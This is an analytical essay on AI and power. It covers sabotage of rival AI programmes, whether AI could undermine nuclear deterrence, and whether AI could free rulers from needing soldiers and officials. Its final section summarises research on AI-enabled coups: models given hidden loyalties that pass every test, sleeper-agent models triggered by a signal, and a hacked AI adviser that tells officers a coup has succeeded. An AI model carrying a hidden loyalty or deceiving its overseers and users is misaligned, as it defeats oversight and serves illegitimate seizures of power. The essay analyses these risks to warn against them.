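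The chapters in the RAND and Perry World House collection differ on where the danger comes from. Sarah Kreps fears a long period in which nobody knows how close the others are, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger because it encourages everyone to neglect safety. He also warns that a state which believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence at all. If he is right, rivals would have much less reason to take desperate measures.

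Mueller argues that beliefs matter more here than facts, because a government might attack if it thought AI could disarm a nuclear power, even if no AI could. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because its leaders found the alternative intolerable, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. But he also thinks they might be content to come second, since they could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering, steal or copy the results, and try to make better use of them. Sabotage would then destroy the research they hoped to copy.

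That seems closer to how China behaves now. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts by most accounts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney suggests that Russia might have a stronger motive for sabotage, because it has little hope of competing in AI itself.

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers how AGI might change the power of the United States and China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests that if China were ahead, the United States should first try sabotage, through infiltration or cyberattack, because this might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls bombing the last and most dangerous option.

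Stokes is less eager for war than the headlines suggested. He writes that bombing data centres would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed, and he wants officials to think about it beforehand, much as an earlier generation thought about nuclear weapons. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reported that he wants Washington to work out what intelligence would justify each step. This is sensible because AI progress is hard to observe. But the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* points out that the report does not consider how China would respond to being bombed, and the whole option depends on that response.

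### The record against nuclear programmes

States have tried before to stop a rival from acquiring a powerful technology. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. Attacks were more likely if the two countries had already fought each other, if the one building the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies differed widely. These conditions fit an American attack on a Chinese AI programme rather well, and a Chinese attack on an American one somewhat less well.

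However, the study concerns targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but neither did. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, during a war already under way, but missed. There is no good precedent for one nuclear power destroying another's most valuable technology programme, which is the threat MAIM relies on.

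When states did attack, they achieved mixed results.

| Attack | Immediate result | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Destroyed the reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret effort |
| Israel on Syria's Al Kibar reactor, 2007 | Destroyed the reactor | Syria never rebuilt it |
| Stuxnet on Iran's Natanz plant, found in 2010 | Broke roughly a thousand centrifuges | Estimates run from almost no delay to about two years |
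| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites | Early American estimates ran from a few months to two years |

The raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the most awkward case for those who trust in sabotage. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and that foreign technicians and inspectors were watching it. The raid destroyed the reactor but seems to have made the government more determined to build a bomb. Saddam Hussein gave the weapons effort far more money and staff, and hid it from the technicians and inspectors. Iraq might have had a bomb in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

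Syria, by contrast, could not easily start again, because it had relied on North Korean help and had few experts or factories of its own. The United States and China are much more like Iraq, and are far better placed to recover than Iraq was, since each has thousands of AI researchers and many other data centres.

Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for the covert sabotage that MAIM envisages. It made centrifuges at Natanz break down while operators' screens showed nothing wrong. It remained secret for a long time and provoked no war. But Iran replaced the broken machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Obama administration officials believed the campaign had delayed Iran's programme by eighteen months to two years, while some outside experts thought the effect was slight.

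The estimates for the June 2025 strikes vary just as much, even though the attackers controlled the air and had studied the targets for years. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. International inspectors could not confirm after the strikes where Iran's more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. The strikes did not settle the matter, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again at the end of February 2026, with aims that went well beyond its nuclear sites.

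A delay of a year or two might still be enough against an AI programme, because a follower in a close race might only need time to catch up, whereas Iran's neighbours had to keep it from a bomb indefinitely. But the states that attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran were all stronger than their targets, and a state trying to stop the world's leader in AI would usually be weaker.

### What the strikes on Amazon's data centres did

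The 2026 war with Iran included the first clear example of a state attacking large commercial data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out the fires.

Amazon divides each of its regions into zones with their own buildings and power supply, so that customers can carry on if one fails. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. This backup works well against accidents, which seldom happen in two places on the same day, but an enemy can hit several zones together. Banks and payment companies were among the customers that lost services. Amazon urged customers to move their work to other parts of the world and warned that repairs would take a long time. TechRadar also reported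 that the attack had put some American military capabilities out of action, but gave no details.

The episode shows that data centres are fragile and that fairly cheap weapons can disable them. It is weaker evidence that China could do the same to sites in Texas or Tennessee. The Gulf sites were within easy range of Iranian drones, and Iran was already at war. Drones with that range can't cross the Pacific, so China would need long-range missiles, ships close to the US coast or agents inside the country.

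An outage also need not end a programme. Amazon's customers needed working computers at that moment, so they suffered as soon as the computers stopped. A company training a model normally saves its progress at intervals, so if it loses the building, it can resume from the last saved copy on other machines. The weights of a finished model fit on a small stack of drives, and the company can store copies in a dozen countries. The company's researchers also keep their knowledge after an attack.

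The chips would be the hardest thing to replace. Buildings can go up quickly. xAI, for example, said it installed the 100,000 processors of its first Colossus site in 122 days in 2024. But if an attacker destroyed a large share of a country's best processors, the country would have to wait for more from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, or take them from commercial customers. A government that cared more about AI supremacy than about commercial services would presumably take them. To cause a long delay, an attacker would have to destroy the commercial processors too, or attack again whenever the programme recovered.

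### Regimes that want only their own country

Sabotage offers much less protection against a regime that wants only to make its rule permanent at home. MAIM threatens the most advanced projects, but a regime that polices its citizens with a copied model can run it on ordinary servers. To disable those servers, foreign states would have to attack many data centres repeatedly, including some that hospitals and banks rely on. They would have little motive to do this, and the ruler could use the attacks to justify harsher repression.

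MAIM might even make such regimes more secure. In Delaney's account, China would attack to preserve its sovereignty, and if the United States backed down, the two countries would share the future. The Communist Party would escape foreign domination, but the people it governs would be no better able to remove it.

### When the threat would deter

The threat of sabotage works best in a close race that lasts for years. A rival a few months behind could erase the leader's advantage by causing a modest delay, and would have a good idea what to look for because it would be building something similar. Each side would also have time to learn how the other reacts to small attacks. These conditions may hold fairly well now, since the leader's computing power is still concentrated in a limited number of huge sites. However, no government has yet shown that it considers the danger great enough to act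 on.

The leading country also has to believe that it would be safe if it held back. If China sabotaged American projects while rushing ahead with its own, the United States would have strong reason to retaliate rather than slow down. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself. Unless both sides could verify those limits, each would suspect the other of secretly trying to dominate, and a promise not to do so would probably not be enough to reassure them. Smaller countries would mostly leave the risk to China or the United States, so deterrence might depend on a single government's willingness to take it.

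Rivals are much less likely to succeed if AI research speeds up suddenly. They might then have only a few weeks to notice the change, convince their leaders to act and carry out an attack large enough to matter, perhaps against a state whose AI had already improved its cyber defences. Governments that want to rely on the threat of such an attack would have to decide in advance what evidence would make them act, and tell the leading state while it could still stop.

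## Whether nuclear weapons would still protect weaker states

A country that can neither match the leader's AI nor sabotage it may still have nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that winning the race to build superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if the winner's AI could stop other nuclear powers from credibly threatening to retaliate. As long as its threat to retaliate remains credible, a nuclear power could lose the race badly and still keep its independence.

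### What retaliation depends on

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If enough of its weapons would survive to destroy several of the attacker's cities, attacking it would be suicidal. The size of the arsenal matters less than whether the weapons would survive, so nuclear states work hard to hide and protect them. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that move between hiding places, while Britain relies entirely on submarines.

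James Fearon explains in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that before nuclear weapons, a country without powerful allies needed large armed forces to defend itself, and so a large economy. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent, and a country usually cares more about its own independence than anyone else cares about ending it.

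In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed three ways an attacker might avoid nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the launch order, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever its rival fired back.

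### How AI could help an attacker

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar is of little use because seawater blocks it. Sound travels further, but modern submarines make very little noise and the ocean is loud. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. AI might find traces that people miss if it combined sonar with satellite images of wakes and readings from magnetic sensors, which detect how steel hulls disturb the magnetic field around them.

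Missile trucks look easier for AI to find. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and governments parade their launchers in public, which provides pictures for training AI to recognize them. In most published models of an attack on these trucks, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a truck might be. If AI narrowed that area, the attacker would need far fewer warheads.

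AI-assisted hacking might also delay an order to retaliate, giving the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and trucks. AI could help the attacker shoot down missiles already in flight by helping to predict their paths, distinguish real warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. He imagines mouse-sized drones that slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large lead in AI could leave the other side unable to retaliate. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he argues that, to succeed, the attacker must destroy almost all of its rivals' weapons, and the few that survive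 must be unable to do unacceptable damage.

Three researchers associated with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, make a more cautious version of this argument. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that defence planning has relied on weapons and science advancing at compatible speeds. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031 and expects the class to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Science can now move much faster. If predictions of protein shapes had kept improving at the rate they did between 1994 and 2016, they would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s.

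AI also makes it cheap to test ideas that are unlikely to work. Generous and colleagues estimate that, for a few hundred dollars, AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods of factoring large numbers, which might help to break codes. They think the same approach would suit the search for new ways to identify undersea vehicles.

The comparison with proteins probably makes finding submarines look too easy. AlphaFold's developers could train it on a large public collection of known protein structures and check its answers against experiments. Nobody has a similar collection of recordings of Chinese submarines trying to hide, and even a very good detection method would need sensors in the right waters. The Los Alamos researchers knew of no AI breakthrough that threatened American military superiority when they wrote in November 2025. Their argument about timing is stronger, because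 it requires only that threats appear faster than a navy can replace its submarines.

### How a weaker state could respond

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI would end nuclear deterrence, mainly because the threatened country would respond. Many of the responses they describe are cheap and need no advanced AI. A navy could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or jam the attacker's sensors. Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can guard the surrounding waters. An army could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster. In a crisis, it could also shoot down the satellites used to find its launchers.

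Fearon adds some more exotic possibilities. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move them into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow. They could protect their command systems by disconnecting them more thoroughly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. Some command bunkers already lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Even an attack that cut off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to launch if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to set off retaliation if its leaders were dead.

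Missile defence has the worst prospects of the three. A defender has less than half an hour to track missiles that travel at about twenty times the speed of sound and may come from unexpected directions. The missiles may also be hidden among many decoys, which often cost less than the interceptors used against them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

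Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a desperate state might hide small nuclear devices in its rival's cities in the same way. This would be extremely dangerous, since the discovery of one could start the war it was meant to prevent. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defences. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that such torpedoes can threaten coastal targets but can't strike command centres and missile forces inland. They would therefore be poor weapons for disarming an enemy, but they might still deter one whose largest cities are ports.

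Fearon thinks a successful first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once. He cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed to find every weapon may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy does not go that far. Some of Aschenbrenner's ideas are harder to rule out, because nobody knows what a system much more intelligent than people might invent. Fearon objects that if we assume AI can do anything physics permits, we can imagine endless threats with no defence against them, but learn little about what governments should do.

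*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that a forthcoming paper by Coates reaches a similar conclusion. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state must reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it would accept. Coates thinks this would require meeting so many demanding technical conditions that even the only state with powerful AI would be unlikely to manage it.

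The Los Alamos researchers disagree with this camp less than one might expect. They doubt that anyone could modify today's weapons to fix every weakness AI might find, so they would prepare many different ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed. They think that if the United States constantly innovated, it could probably always keep the ability to respond with force an attacker would find unacceptable. They disagree with Fearon mainly about how much has to change and how soon.

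### The odds of a perfect strike

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear warheads, and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, whether by destroying it on the ground, blocking the order to launch it or shooting it down. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 37% chance of stopping all 100 (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance of stopping all 100 | Average number that get through |
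|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 38,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker could stop 99.9% of warheads by combining three methods that are each less effective. If its first strike destroyed 90% of the warheads, hacking stopped 90% of the rest from being launched, and missile defences intercepted 90% of those that were, only one warhead in a thousand would get through. This assumes that each method would work just as well on the warheads that had escaped the earlier ones.

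Whether a 90% chance of complete success is good enough depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike completely succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of attacking. If we ignore that cost, a leader with a 37% chance of success would attack only for a prize worth at least 1.7 times the damage. At 90%, a prize worth about a tenth of the damage would be enough. Most leaders would presumably still refuse to risk their cities, but a ruler who wanted permanent control of the world and cared little about his own citizens might take the risk.

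The formula treats all failures alike, although a failed strike in the 99.9% case would usually let through a single warhead. Specialists disagree about how much this matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long been to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Nobody can calculate how much damage a particular leader would find unacceptable.

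Real failures would not be independent, which could raise or lower the attacker's chance of stopping all 100 warheads. If its defence works perfectly 99% of the time and fails completely the other 1%, each warhead still has a 99% chance of being stopped, but the chance of stopping all 100 rises from 37% to 99%. When the defence fails, all 100 land. If the attacker instead has 99 perfect interceptors against 100 warheads, each warhead again has a 99% chance of being stopped, but one always gets through.

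Both patterns could occur in a real war. Britain normally keeps only one armed submarine on patrol, so an attacker that found it and also struck the others in port could stop every British warhead. Britain's protection therefore depends on its number of separate hiding places, which is much smaller than its number of warheads. A new kind of decoy might fool all of an attacker's sensors at once, so that a failed strike would leave many weapons intact. The first explosions would also warn everyone else, making the remaining weapons harder to destroy.

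The attacker would also have to trust its own estimate. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A navy can practise following submarines in peacetime, but the attacker can't rehearse destroying all of them at the same time as every missile truck and silo, and its rival may keep its best decoys secret until war breaks out. Suppose a leader's advisers say they can stop each warhead with 99.9% probability, but the leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the true figure is only 95%. The leader's estimate of the chance of stopping every warhead then falls from 90% to about 73%.

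Doubts like these could deter an attack that would have worked. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it and be willing to act on it. Leaders can also trust an AI system too much, and Horowitz (2026) warns that the consequences could be serious if the system was trained on too little data or could be hacked. An overconfident leader might launch a strike that failed, which would be a disaster for both countries. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to deter a leader who asks hard questions than one whose advisers are afraid to give bad news.

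### If threats arrive faster than responses

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. For stretches between the 1960s and the 1980s, for example, the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, so the American advantage lasted for years, though it was never enough for a successful first strike.

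A sudden leap in AI could open a more dangerous gap, especially if it came from software. Other governments could see a state filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, but they might not notice that it had become much better at analysing the images and signals it already collected. The attacker's military would still need time to test the new methods and work out how to use them. Within days or weeks, its rival could hang up nets, scatter its trucks and send more submarines to sea, but it could not build new submarines. In a very fast transition, the rival's security would depend largely on whether those quick measures were enough.

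Some ways of preserving a nuclear deterrent could make accidental war more likely. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Goldstein and Salib expect countries to take serious risks if they think they are about to lose their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. These countries might let junior officers launch weapons in case an attack cuts off the leadership, or launch as soon as they receive warning of an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

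France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of the most important nuclear decisions. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, some nuclear powers would probably not do the same, since automatic retaliation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. Fearon considers a panicked attack during a crisis more likely than a carefully planned one.

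### Signs that deterrence was weakening

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether nuclear deterrence was still working, because an advance in AI leaves no airborne evidence like the radioactive particles from a nuclear test. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how aircraft with paper filters collected such particles after the first Soviet test. Even then, some American officials refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw further intelligence.

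The most direct evidence that nuclear weapons were losing their protective value would be a navy that could follow several of a rival's missile submarines at once, for months, and find them again after they tried to escape. For missile defence, the best evidence would be repeated success against large salvos with realistic decoys, in tests where the defenders did not know what was coming. One successful test against a single missile would prove very little. It would also be worrying if a nuclear-armed rival gave in when a leading state threatened something it cared about deeply, such as its territory or the survival of its government.

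Changes in how states handle their weapons are easier to observe but harder to interpret. If Russia or China kept many more submarines at sea, dispersed its missile trucks in peacetime or gave local commanders authority to launch, it would probably be worried about a first strike. But the worry might be mistaken, or the state's response might make its weapons safe enough from one. China, for example, has built more than 300 missile silos in recent years, giving an attacker many more targets to destroy.

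Earlier warnings that nuclear deterrence was failing are a reason for some scepticism. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars announced in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning seventeen years later. Nobody has attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear power since 2006, though this doesn't prove the scholars wrong, because a state might be able to carry one out and choose not to. But no state, including the United States, seems to have been able to use an advantage in sensors and missiles to give orders to Russia or China.

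### What nuclear weapons don't protect

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and some of those couldn't strike every possible opponent. India's missiles can reach China but not the United States. Many other countries, including Japan, South Korea and most of NATO, rely on American protection. That protection might help them against China if China believed the United States would risk its own cities for theirs, but it would be worthless if the United States were the state seeking domination. Britain and France could offer to protect their neighbours instead, but their arsenals are much smaller.

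States without nuclear weapons have some protection from nuclear threats. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a state that carried out such a threat could face sanctions, a ruined reputation and lasting efforts by other states to combine against it. Some scholars also think a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons has developed. The United States lost the war in Vietnam without using them. But a state with a large lead in AI might not need to make nuclear threats, and sanctions would deter it less if it no longer depended on trade.

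Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from an opponent that has no nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that it would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons could find and hit them. If he is right, a country that can buy or build good AI would have some protection, but one that can't would have to rely on allies or try to get nuclear weapons before the leading AI state stopped it.

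Deterrence is also badly suited to gradual losses. No government would start a nuclear war because another country's economy was growing faster than its own. If one country slowly outgrew the rest of the world, as Davidson thinks possible, a nuclear threat might never be believable at any point. Fearon and Winter-Levy would reply that wealth alone does not let a state rule a nuclear power. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have been unable to make it disarm.

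That reply is convincing as long as North Korea's missiles would get through. A system costing $3.5 trillion over twenty years would take about 0.6% of current American output each year. If the American economy became ten times as large, the same share would pay for ten such systems. A poor country could no longer easily overwhelm the defense with decoys either. If a decoy cost a tenth as much as an interceptor and both sides spent the same share of their output, a state with thirty times its rival's output could buy three interceptors for every decoy. The rival could still try torpedoes or smuggled bombs, but gradual economic growth might eventually let the richer state overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent, even though a sudden breakthrough in AI could not.

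A state could also attack anonymously, so that its victim would not know whom to retaliate against. Generous and colleagues worry that AI might produce cyberattacks or slow-acting biological weapons that nobody could trace. Such attacks could weaken a nuclear power, but a state that wanted to rule it would eventually have to reveal itself.

Nuclear weapons do not protect people from their own government. Citizens have none, and no foreign government would risk its cities to free them. The weapons help the ruler by deterring foreign invasions like the one that toppled the Khmer Rouge. Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than China, South Korea or the United States cares about removing him, so he should win the auction-like contest between nuclear powers. If Fearon is right that AI will not end nuclear deterrence, a single global ruler is less likely,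 but nuclear-armed dictators will also be safer from foreign intervention.

A nuclear arsenal protects a regime only from outsiders. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991. They were of no use against republics that wanted to leave, or against officials and soldiers who would no longer fight to keep the state together.

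## Whether a ruler would still need citizens and soldiers

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past several thousand armed police, soldiers and militiamen. Local leaders did not want a massacre, no clear order to shoot came from Berlin, and the police stood back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that spring, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters. The Chinese government jailed him and sent other commanders, whose soldiers killed at least several hundred people on the night of 3 June.

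A dictator can't clear a square, collect taxes or run a power station without people who could refuse. But as Xu's case shows, one refusal achieves little unless enough other people refuse too. If AI could do these people's jobs, a ruler might not have to worry about refusals.

### Campaigns since 1900

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a region. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had visibly helped cause the result. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

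Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns do better because more people are willing to join them, and because violence against unarmed people tends to turn others against the regime. When a regime used violence, large-scale defections by its security forces made a campaign more than four times as likely to succeed. Overt aid from a foreign state also helped, but international sanctions made no measurable difference.

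However, defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. The rest succeeded without them, sometimes because civilian officials stopped cooperating instead. Stephan and Chenoweth had expected nonviolent methods to make soldiers more likely to defect, but they found no significant effect. Their study is therefore good evidence that regimes are vulnerable when soldiers defect, but weaker evidence that peaceful protest persuades them to.

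The way Stephan and Chenoweth chose and classified campaigns is open to criticism. They took the nonviolent campaigns from books and articles about nonviolent movements, then asked experts to check the list. Most of the violent ones came from a database of wars that had each killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A movement that the police broke up in its first week would probably not appear in the data. If the police had crushed another 100 unrecorded nonviolent campaigns for every 100 on the list, the true success rate of nonviolent campaigns would be about 27%, almost the same as the recorded rate for violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth call this bias the study's major limitation. It matters a great deal here because a regime would use AI surveillance largely to stop movements before they grew large enough to be noticed.

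Some of the labels are also debatable. The African National Congress, for example, used both peaceful and violent methods in South Africa. About 40% of the campaigns that Chenoweth now classes as nonviolent had a violent fringe. "Success" can be brief. Egyptians forced out Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but the army took power again two years later.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the data to 2019 and found that nonviolent campaigns had become less successful. Their success rate reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, succeeding 8% of the time. According to Peace Science Digest, which summarises research on conflict, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met with some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. This suggests that rulers can usually find people willing to use lethal force against such campaigns.

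Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. Peak participation in nonviolent campaigns averaged 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied more on street marches, which social media makes easy to arrange, and less on strikes, which do more damage to a regime. More than half of the later campaigns had violent fringes, compared with about a third in earlier decades. Chenoweth gives less weight to governments having become better at repression.

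This may underrate the governments. If the police arrest organisers early and frighten others into staying at home, a movement will look small and badly organised. The growing number of campaigns may also have contributed to the decline. People started a record 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from 60 in the previous decade. If many of the extra ones had little chance of success, the average success rate would have fallen even if no regime had become harder to overthrow.

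If resistance campaigns succeed one time in three, a regime that faced one every twenty years would have only about a 13% chance of surviving a century. To entrench itself, it would have to stop nearly all campaigns from forming or be almost certain to defeat each one.

Rulers have long chosen soldiers who are unlikely to sympathise with protesters. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, for example, recruited many of its security forces from Sunnis abroad, who had little in common with the mostly Shia protesters of 2011. It crushed the movement with help from Saudi troops. Replacing soldiers with robots would take this policy further, because robots would have no sympathy for protesters at all.

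### What officers expect of one another

A ruler also has to worry about a coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in his 2014 book *Seizing Power* that a coup's success depends less on how many officers support the plotters than on what officers expect one another to do. Most officers want above all to avoid a civil war within the army and ending up on the losing side, so they go along with a coup they think will succeed, even though many of them dislike it. Plotters therefore try to seize the radio or television station early and announce that they have already won, even if they control little else.

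The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 fits this account well. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they should have had plenty of force. But they looked nervous at a televised press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Commanders began to doubt that others would obey, and the coup collapsed within three days.

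If Singh is right, a small number of reliable troops can matter far more than their share of the army suggests. Suppose that one of 100 commanders will join a coup only after seeing one unit move, another only after seeing two, and so on up to 100. Nobody will go first, so nothing happens. Now add a single automated unit that moves when the plotter orders it to. The first commander joins, then the second, and eventually all 100. In a real army, the number of units each commander needs to see would not be spaced so evenly. If no commander would move before seeing ten units, for instance, the plotter would need ten automated ones. But automating a small part of the army might still be enough to win over the rest.

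### Which refusals AI could remove

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a country without persuading many others to help. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, along with robots that can do everything a soldier does.

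The simplest way to use such AI would be to replace people with systems that obey the leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that he must be able to command them because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but don't specify which comes first when they conflict. If he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out where human soldiers would have hesitated. Similar systems in ministries would replace officials who might delay an order or leak it to the press.

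Workers would lose influence too. Hadshar argues that strikes fail once machines do all the work. Forethought adds that governments funded by oil revenue are often less attentive to their citizens because they don't need the citizens' money. A government that could raise most of its revenue from AI companies might behave the same way.

A country could try to prevent this by requiring its military AI to obey the constitution, but a hidden loyalty could defeat that rule. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the company's researchers with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the army buys one of these systems, which passes every test and gives no sign of its loyalty until he tells it to act. The engineers, inspectors and army buyers who might have objected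 never discover the loyalty.

Secretly adding a loyalty to a major AI model would be hard today. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until a certain signal appears, but Forethought describes present deception of this kind as basic and easy to discover. It would also take a lot of work by people who might talk. The danger would come if AI did that work instead, and if the developer's AI was so far ahead that outside inspectors could not keep up.

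Some plotters might be able to seize power without putting any AI into the army or the ministries. If they alone could use the most capable systems, those systems could design weapons for them, hack the army's equipment or find weaknesses in the constitution. The plotters would no longer need to recruit experts who might refuse or expose the plot, and their opponents would have nothing comparable. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, except that each officer would get a separate message.

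| What the plotter has | Whose refusal stops mattering | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI that openly obeys the leader | Soldiers, officials and striking workers | Wide use of AI in the army, government and economy |
| AI with a hidden loyalty | Engineers, inspectors and army buyers who would object if they knew | Control of AI development, and a loyalty that tests can't find |
| Sole use of the most capable AI | Experts and allies the plotter would otherwise have to recruit | A large lead over everyone else, kept within a small group |

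For the most part, a dictator already in power would need only openly obedient AI. He could install it gradually, perhaps starting with the secret police. Later he could replace even his closest allies with it. Splits among such allies have often given protesters a chance to succeed.

The handover from people to machines is probably the hardest part of the ruler's plan. Until the machines can do everything, people have to buy, install and repair them, and many of those people would be helping to make themselves powerless. Generals usually notice when a ruler builds up a rival force. Forethought replies that each step may look reasonable by itself, especially in wartime, and that people may dismiss warnings about coups as speculative. This would be true of a robot army bought to fight a foreign enemy, but much less so of one stationed around the capital.

 

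### Facial recognition and unrest in China

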